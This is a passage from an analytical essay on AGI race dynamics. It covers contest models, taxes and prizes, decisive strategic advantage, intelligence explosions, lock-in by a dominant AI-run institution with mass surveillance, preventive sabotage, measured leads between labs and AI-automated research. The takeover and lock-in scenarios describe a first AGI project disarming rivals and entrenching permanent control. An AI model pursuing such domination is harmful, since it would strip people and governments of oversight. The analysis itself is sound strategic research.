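A tax on AGI has the opposite effect. If the government takes 25% of the main prize, the coefficient becomes 0.75 × 0.4/0.25 − 0.6 = 0.6.

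| Case | First team invests | Second team invests | Chance that either reaches AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise their chance of winning | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First team maximises profit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| Second prize worth 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 25% tax on AGI | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Second prize and tax together | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In every row except the second, both teams maximise their chance of winning. In the last row, the tax and the second prize cancel out exactly, which is a problem for Naudé and Dimitri because they recommend both. They expect a second prize to encourage investment and so produce a better AGI. They acknowledge that it would also make AGI more likely to arrive, and so make public control more urgent. But the model doesn't link investment to safety, so it captures only the policy's drawback. A second prize could even start a race that nobody would otherwise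 enter. At c = 0.7, neither team can break even on AGI alone, but with the second prize the first team invests about 0.11.

The result also depends on the second prize being extra money. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) studies contests that award a fixed sum according to players' rank. If each further unit of effort costs no more than the last, a single first prize draws the most total effort, so moving part of it to the runner-up would reduce that total. Giving developers a share in a rival's success is closer to splitting a fixed prize than to adding the bonus Naudé and Dimitri propose.

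### Public procurement and patents

Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments could offer the second prize by buying AI. Governments could use the contracts to require built-in constraints, such as limits on a system's autonomy, and to pay for technologies that complement human abilities instead of replacing them. They could also use the contracts to bring competing firms into a joint project. Naudé and Dimitri say this would essentially nationalise AGI.

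The constraints are the most attractive part of the proposal, but the model includes only the money. The sums would also have to be very large. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, a second prize of 0.2 times that value is $200 billion. A $5 billion prize would raise the first team's investment by only 1%. Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so it could easily turn down a small contract with demanding conditions.

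UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, a government project that puts safety before speed can encourage private competitors to be more careful. A public project could therefore be useful without outspending the private ones.

Naudé and Dimitri also want procurement to spread knowledge and tools. In their model this would not slow the race, because if the second team learned enough to match the first, total investment would stay at 1.0, split between the two. Gan concludes instead that if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real open releases fall well short of this, because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

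The patent proposal is the least developed of the four. An AGI that could invent things might bring its owner many patents, so Naudé and Dimitri suggest changing patent law to make the prize smaller. They expect strong patent protection to draw more teams into the race. In their model, though, a bigger prize usually makes the leading team spend more without drawing in others. If patents raised the value of AGI from 1 to 1.5, the first team would invest 1.8 and the second would still stay out.

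### Taxing the winner

Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing AGI according to how friendly the system is. A government would give the system a score, f, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In a simple version of the rule, the tax rate is 1 − f. In the example, a rate of 62.5% or more would stop the first team from investing.

No team in the model can choose to build a friendlier system, so the tax can make AGI less likely but not safer. The tax could do more if teams had that choice. In a hypothetical race between two teams, both with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the careless team pays 0.25 per unit of research and would build a system that scores 0.5. The careful team pays 0.30 and would build one that scores 1. Without the tax, the careless team has the higher coefficient, 1.0 against 0.73, and races alone. With the tax, its coefficient drops to 0.2 and the careful team races alone.

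For this to work, developers would have to be able to predict the score when they invest, and the government would have to measure it correctly. A dangerous system that looked friendly would be taxed lightly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes measurement among the problems with AI taxes, along with leakage, which occurs when the taxed activity moves elsewhere. In the original example, if only the first team's country imposes a 25% tax, both teams have a coefficient of 0.6, and at any higher rate the second team takes over the race. Two countries are therefore enough to cause leakage. Naudé and Dimitri accept that AI taxes would ultimately need global coordination, but in 2020 they thought the need was perhaps not acute, because only a handful of countries did most of the advanced research.

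The tax also conflicts with the model's basic assumption that the winner takes all. Naudé and Dimitri adopt this assumption without testing it from earlier writers, including Armstrong and colleagues and Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2008 that the first AGI could suppress any other. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, start from the same idea, though they say only that AGI "may" have winner-takes-all effects. A firm that owned what Naudé and Dimitri call "a world-dominating technology" might refuse to pay the tax, much as the winner might break its promise under a windfall clause. A team that expects to get away with this will invest as if there were no tax. The tax can therefore restrain the race only if the winner still has to obey a government.

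Governments could get around this by collecting the money earlier, for example through the excise taxes on specific AI activities that Faivre and Cen also discuss. In the model, a tax that adds a third to the cost of each unit of investment has the same effect as a 25% tax on the prize and raises the same expected revenue. Under either tax, the first team invests 0.6 and its chance of reaching AGI falls to 0.20. Developers would have to pay the investment tax while they still depended on others for chips and electricity. But a flat charge on research would apply equally to careful and careless teams, so it would lose the link to friendliness that made the original proposal appealing.

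## How the first success could become permanent

A winner that could ignore its taxes and its promises would need more than a head start. Its lead would have to grow, or at least hold, while it used that lead to stop its rivals, and the order it then set up would have to survive. Any of these conditions can fail without the others failing, though people who call the AGI race one-shot tend to treat them as a single event.

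The usual term for such a winner's position, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a phrase quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The term describes what an actor could do, so a leader might have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it.

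### How a short lead could grow

The main reason to expect a lead to grow is that AI could speed up AI research. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The best-known passage, reprinted by Gizmodo, describes an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind and calls the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The passage is about humanity and its machines and mentions no competing developers or timetable, so it doesn't show that one developer would go through the explosion alone.

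Suppose developer A's AI becomes good enough to do most of A's research, and developer B's AI will reach the same level three months later. Once A's AI reaches that level, A progresses ten times as fast as before (a figure chosen only for illustration), so when B's AI catches up to it, A has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. A's lead, meaning the time B needs to reach the capability A has at that point, then depends on what happens to B.

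| Assumption | Gap when B reaches that level, in months of ordinary progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| B stays at the old pace | 30 | 30 months |
| B also becomes ten times faster | 30 | 3 months |
| As above, but half of research time goes on experiments that AI can't speed up | 5.5 | 3 months |
| Public discoveries make everyone ten times faster at once | 3 | 9 days |

In the first row, A pulls further ahead every month. The second row is more natural unless something holds B back, because B has just reached the level that made A faster. In that row, the capability gap is ten times what it was, but B can reach A's current level in three months.

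The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once overlooked this difference. In 2019 he argued that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden takeoff. He started from the view of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year technological lead in the industrial era would have been enough to take over the world. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common. He also expected a leader that hoarded its discoveries to pull further ahead.

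Kokotajlo withdrew that last step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of a leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in time shrinks, as in the last row of the table. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

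The correction doesn't remove the danger, because Kokotajlo still believes that the lead needed for a takeover gets shorter as progress speeds up. A lead that stays the same length could therefore become decisive. Three months at ten times the ordinary pace equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, but at 100 times the pace it equals 25 years, which is close to his threshold. The threshold is a guess based on history, and he calls his model "a bit janky".

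Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. He also argues that hoarding is a handicap, since a project that won't trade can't get others' equipment and private know-how. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if lobbying and other influence let it take control.

Limits on experiments greatly reduce the gain from faster thinking. In the third row, a month's worth of progress still takes 0.55 months, so research is only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. If progress also has a ceiling, B reaches it three months after A and the lead disappears.

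Factories are slower still. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A developer with a three-month lead could not build either in that time.

Sytsma models a longer period, in which a leading and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each bloc learns how to improve its AI by using it, and the income from that use pays for more hardware. In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the model's dynamics tended to bring the two back towards equality.

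These shares are not probabilities. For the rate at which a gap in AI quality compounds, Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so by design the rate was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Roughly 78% of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The headline result therefore depends mostly on the disputed assumption that better AI widens its owner's lead. Still, the 5% means that reinvested income can occasionally produce dominance without an intelligence explosion.

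### Outgrowing, starving or disarming rivals

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 essay, starts from the idea that AI and robots are labour that an economy can manufacture. More output then buys more labour, which produces more output, and growth keeps getting faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

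where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger has 3 times the other's output after 25 years, 6 times after 40 and 11 times after 45. Under ordinary growth at equal rates it would still have twice as much. (At 50 years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only part of the path.)

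If other countries can trade with each other, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the countries producing the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded with each other. Davidson finds it plausible that a country leading in AI could pass half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, and he thinks the most likely route is for them to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

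The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who develop it to those who copy it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article that accompanies Sytsma's report, gives Britain's machinery monopoly and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples of earlier leads lost through diffusion. Davidson notes that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build. It included a graph showing that the model performed better when it did more computing per answer. Competitors can also copy a model by training on its answers, or a robot by taking it apart.

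The leading country would also have to stop its own companies from selling AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable when used with them. German workers, for example, might use it to build better robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more machines in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading.

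A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks this would be easier than Davidson does. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, no human employees hold the secrets and no human spies can join the team. With a long enough head start, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is fair for research secrets but much weaker for machines that a country has to sell abroad to profit from.

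The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology's spread within a country matters more than its invention. On this view, the state that gains most from AGI is the one that puts it to use across its economy, which may not be the one that builds it first. Winning the race would then be less likely to lead to world dominance, but laggards still might not catch up. A follower could match the leader's best model and still fall behind because it had fewer chips to run it on. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the American frontier under export controls, but not that China could match the United States in using AI across its economy.

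A single company would have a harder time. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and doubles it every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. But he estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did then, because AI might by that point be well above human level.

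Force could make the first success permanent more quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists things the first project to build superintelligence might be able to do, including raising its own army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and sabotaging their AI projects. The note calls this speculative, and the list assumes an intelligence explosion large enough to make these actions possible. The note also considers private companies the least likely to succeed, because a government can monitor and seize a company on its own soil.

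### What rivals could do beforehand

Rivals who see this coming could act before it happens. They could threaten war, steal the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), withhold parts needed to make chips, or bomb data centres. Sabotage can change the result even if the damage is temporary. If it delays developer A by four months just before A's research speeds up, developer B goes from three months behind to one month ahead.

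Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy called mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a strategy in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. The one-shot argument doesn't rule out such a threat, but the threat fails if rivals notice the bid too late or the leader has protected its data centres too well.

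Timing also matters in Sytsma's model, which tests a package of measures that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware once its income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevents a 100-fold gap in 6% of cases in which a lead in AI quality feeds on itself and in 68% of cases in which it doesn't. At full strength, the figures are 12% and 93%. Starting the full-strength package earlier raises the 12% to about 25%. The model imposes these measures by changing the leader's growth rates, so it leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would enforce them.

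The leader also has a reason to strike. In the single-round version of Root's model, the United States and China sabotage each other in equilibrium, although both would grow most by cooperating. Believing in a decisive advantage can be enough to cause this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

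Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also think an all-out race driven by this belief is dangerous. Their proposed strategy, AGI Rideout, is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers resilience, restraint and mutual assurance to threats of preventive war. A country that could survive its rival's success would have less reason to attack beforehand. Resilience would also make the rival's advantage less decisive, which would weaken the premise that the race is a one-shot game. Sabotage leaves that premise in place and aims to stop the rival before it succeeds.

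### Why the winner's order might last

Even a leader that has overtaken everyone could later lose its position. Davidson points out that others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. One way to prevent this is to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share after its technological lead had gone, though other countries might not allow this.

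Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that lock-in could last. The argument was thin before then, and Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on lock-in in his essays about the importance of this century, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

Finnveden and colleagues begin with why governments have fallen. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other governments fell because leaders died and their successors wanted something different, new technology changed what people valued, or soldiers and officials joined a coup. An institution that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. If AI systems did its essential work and reliably shared its aims, it would also have no ageing leaders to replace and no human soldiers who could desert.

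Storing several copies of those aims could keep them from changing by accident. Suppose each stored copy of a rule has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution restores whatever most copies agree on. The chance that most copies are corrupt is 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would spread its copies around the world to survive earthquakes and wars. It could store whole AI minds in the same way and restart them in their original state to judge new cases.

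The institution could also watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, about $10 an hour bought roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Using that much computing power to run an AI watching each of 8 billion people 24 hours a day would have cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. They note that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one decade, the yearly cost would still exceed the output of the 2022 world economy if prices fell 6-fold, but would be about $2 trillion if they fell 300-fold. They also expect AI to make the world far richer, and doubt that control would require nearly this much surveillance.

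On these grounds they think a dominant institution could last for millions of years, and quite possibly trillions. This is a claim about what is feasible, and it assumes that the institution is already dominant and that its builders have worked out how to make AI share its aims. It therefore supports only the last step of the one-shot argument.

Several things could still undo such an order. AI systems have to keep learning, which might gradually change their aims. Error correction wouldn't catch this, because the systems would be processing the data correctly. The institution could limit the risk by resetting its systems often or by banning research that might destabilise them, though this would slow its own progress somewhat. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about hacking, since a centralised world might fall to a single attack that a divided one would survive. They treat alien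 civilisations as the main exception to the order's stability.

A winning coalition could split as well. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and never form the first bloc, unless a shared ideology or binding commitment held them together. The winners could also choose not to make their rule permanent. Forethought's 2026 note recommends that any international AGI project start under a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

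The race argument requires much less permanence than Finnveden and colleagues defend. The threat of retaliation in 2100 would hardly deter a government deciding whether to race this year, so an order that collapsed after 50 years could still make the game one-shot for everyone who had played it.

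## Whether leads in frontier AI last and grow

An order that shut out its rivals for even 50 years would have to begin with a developer that took the lead and kept it. No company has done that so far. The lead among countries has been much steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. OpenAI's o1 held the record at the end of 2024. On Epoch AI's list of record-setters, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist split the index up by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that Anthropic had since taken the lead.

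That makes at least three changes of leader in about two years, and the current leader depends on the index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google first on its own index in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

For developers further back, evaluators usually give the gap in months. Dborin's *Prediction* describes how to measure it for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by finding when a closed model first scored as high as the best open model. Dborin also forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best open models are still some months behind.

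CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes a similar comparison between Chinese and American models using its own benchmarks. A British government institute has compared open and closed models on hacking alone, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also compares them on hacking alone.

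| Follower and leader | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking only | Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking only | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models | Epoch AI | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
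| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |

Only the first two rows give two measurements of the same gap by the same evaluator. The lag grew from three months to four and the score gap from 7 points to 8, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a slight widening. Later estimates for China are mixed. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate at the low end of the range. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

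Even a single evaluator's estimates of the lag in months and the gap in points can be hard to reconcile. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of about seven months, not four. The mismatch is probably partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If a new closed model scores above the level that open models later reach, the extra points widen the gap in score but don't lengthen the lag.

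The race looks much closer when the gap is measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7% in April (Caixin Global, 2026), so these figures clearly don't measure the same thing.

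The percentage gap between leader and follower also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. Suppose the leader answers 90% of questions correctly and the follower 80%. The follower's score is 11% lower, and the follower makes twice as many mistakes. A year later they score 98% and 96%. The follower's score is now only 2% lower, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes.

A lag in months has a different weakness, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level matters more for lock-in, and the two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. In the earlier example where only the first of two developers speeds up tenfold, an evaluator would report a lag of three months when the real lead was 30 months.

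### What the public figures miss

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chart of its base models ends with an internal one that is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. The Rundown AI notes that a lab can use a new model for its own research before anyone else gets it. If a leader holds a model back for safety reasons, its public lead shrinks, but its private lead may not. Followers can have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

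Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost three times SpaceXAI's computing power, so it could have run nearly three times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

A developer that is months behind can still be capable of serious cyberattacks. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model from China's Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The one-shot argument holds only if the losers can't strike back, and a six-month lag in hacking skill isn't enough by itself to stop them.

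### How followers catch up

The best-documented recent advantage came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, after which Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

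So OpenAI had about a year in which it was improving much faster than before and Anthropic wasn't. On Epoch AI's figures, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6, so a year like that is worth about 8 points, but Anthropic still caught up. This is one case, and Anthropic may have worked the method out for itself rather than learned it from OpenAI, but this kind of catching up should stop if the one-shot argument is right.

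Published ideas don't help every follower equally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that yield large gains only in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A follower with few chips could read the paper and gain almost nothing. Publication would then widen the gap between developers with many chips and those with few, though it would still narrow the gap between two developers with many chips.

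Employees also carry ideas from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so the company that caught up with OpenAI started with some of OpenAI's know-how. Export controls and security clearances don't stop engineers from changing jobs within San Francisco.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. But it requires access to the rival's model, so a follower can't distil a model that its owner keeps private unless it breaks in. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures on Chinese labs.

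Stealing the leader's weights would close the gap in a day, at least for that model. The thief would still need chips to run it and people who could build its successor, though the people would matter much less if the stolen model could do the research itself.

AI companies sometimes reach the same result at almost the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). If either company had been years ahead in mathematics, its rival could hardly have released its own proof the same day.

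The timing of the two proofs is decent evidence that two American developers were close in one field in one month, but it has no bearing on the other nine or so developers. Even for these two, the evidence is limited. One company may have finished weeks earlier and published only when it saw or expected the other's proof, in which case the timing reflects rivalry in publicity more than equality in research. One may also have needed a hundred times as much computing power as the other, which the proofs wouldn't reveal. And people notice coincidences but rarely count the results that only one company produced.

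### Is AI-driven research pulling the leaders away?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, the developer with the best AI might start to extend its lead. OpenAI has published the most about this. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) compared its researchers' inputs (agent use and spending), how they spent their time, and their output, including code and experiments. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

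Results varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000.

None of this measures how much faster OpenAI is making better models. When it published earlier figures in September, experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the supply of chips. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes the agents' contribution hard to separate from the effect of more chips. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had also needed a person to step in. OpenAI measured only itself, and if rivals' agents improved just as much, no company gained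 on the others.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

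A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been describing how the work gets done rather than how fast it goes. The October report has better support because it drew on an index.

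The most dramatic numbers come from OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The record uses a measure called log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns in this way to every word (strictly, every token) in a text, so a lower value means better predictions.

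Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In a fit with two straight lines, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that the models typically assigned to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

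Something clearly changed at OpenAI, but it may not have been automation. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. The record fits this explanation, since it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A company making up for lost time would improve quickly for a while and then slow down, whereas one whose AI was driving the research should keep improving quickly. The steep line covers only about nine months, which is too short to tell yet which is happening.

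After pretraining, developers also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend, but two broad capability indexes did not. METR researchers have suggested as an explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis.

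In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The levels of the two curves can't be compared to measure the lead, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data.

Anthropic may offer better evidence of a real speed-up. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She bases this on METR's investigation inside the company, though she did not work on that investigation.

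Outsiders have had trouble checking this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the points fit well with a single jump at the Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents explain the change at all. OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, about a year apart. If reasoning models caused the first doubling, the other company's later adoption of the same method could have caused the second.

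Naam argues that AI can do much less inside these companies than benchmarks imply. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents actually manage at an 80% success rate, and 41 times as long as those agents at Google manage. This is a good reason to doubt that AI research is close to full automation. It matters less for leads, because a modest speed-up could still widen a lead if only the leader had it.

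### Evidence that would settle the matter, and evidence that can't

If automation were locking in a winner, the developer with the most automated research should pull further ahead of rivals with similar computing power as automation rises, in both points and months, and remain in first place. Stable or shrinking gaps would count against lock-in, especially if followers kept up while using less automation. A gap that grew in points but not in months would be ambiguous, because it would also appear if all developers accelerated together.

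So far the evidence leans against a runaway leader. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. Yet at the end of that period Google took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, just after reporting no speed-up from AI. The gap between open and closed models has widened, but only by a month, and Epoch AI measured it before most of the increase in OpenAI's success rate. China has been several months behind for years, so a lead can persist without growing.

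All of this comes from a period in which people still do much of the research, and past catching up may be a poor guide to what happens once they don't. Suppose that AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. A developer that has automated 46% of its research then works 1.85 times as fast as before, and a rival at 40% works 1.67 times as fast. The first is only 11% faster than the second. At 99% and 93%, the same six-point difference makes the first developer seven times as fast as its rival. Two companies could therefore stay level for years and separate within months, without either doing anything new. (Experiments that take weeks however clever the researcher is would keep the ratio well below seven.)

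Rivals could also find it harder to catch up once a leader's AI did the research. The leader would have less reason to publish, fewer employees for rivals to hire, and perhaps no public model for them to distil. Rivals could still steal from the leader, or automate their own research a few months later and speed up just as much.

This argument defends the one-shot view against the record so far, but it is not evidence for that view. Those who rely on it should say in advance how much automation the threshold requires. Otherwise, whenever a follower catches up, they can reply that the threshold had not been reached.

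## Whether a single-round race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game

Even if the first success is final and nobody can punish a developer for having raced, restraint is still possible if the race is a coordination game. Whether it is one depends on whether a developer would be worse off racing alone than under mutual restraint. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

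### A catastrophe that cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

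Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because the catastrophe hits both players, whoever caused it. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which a player is indifferent between leading and following, this term cancels. What remains is the pre-emption threshold:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

Above this value, each player would rather lead than follow, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

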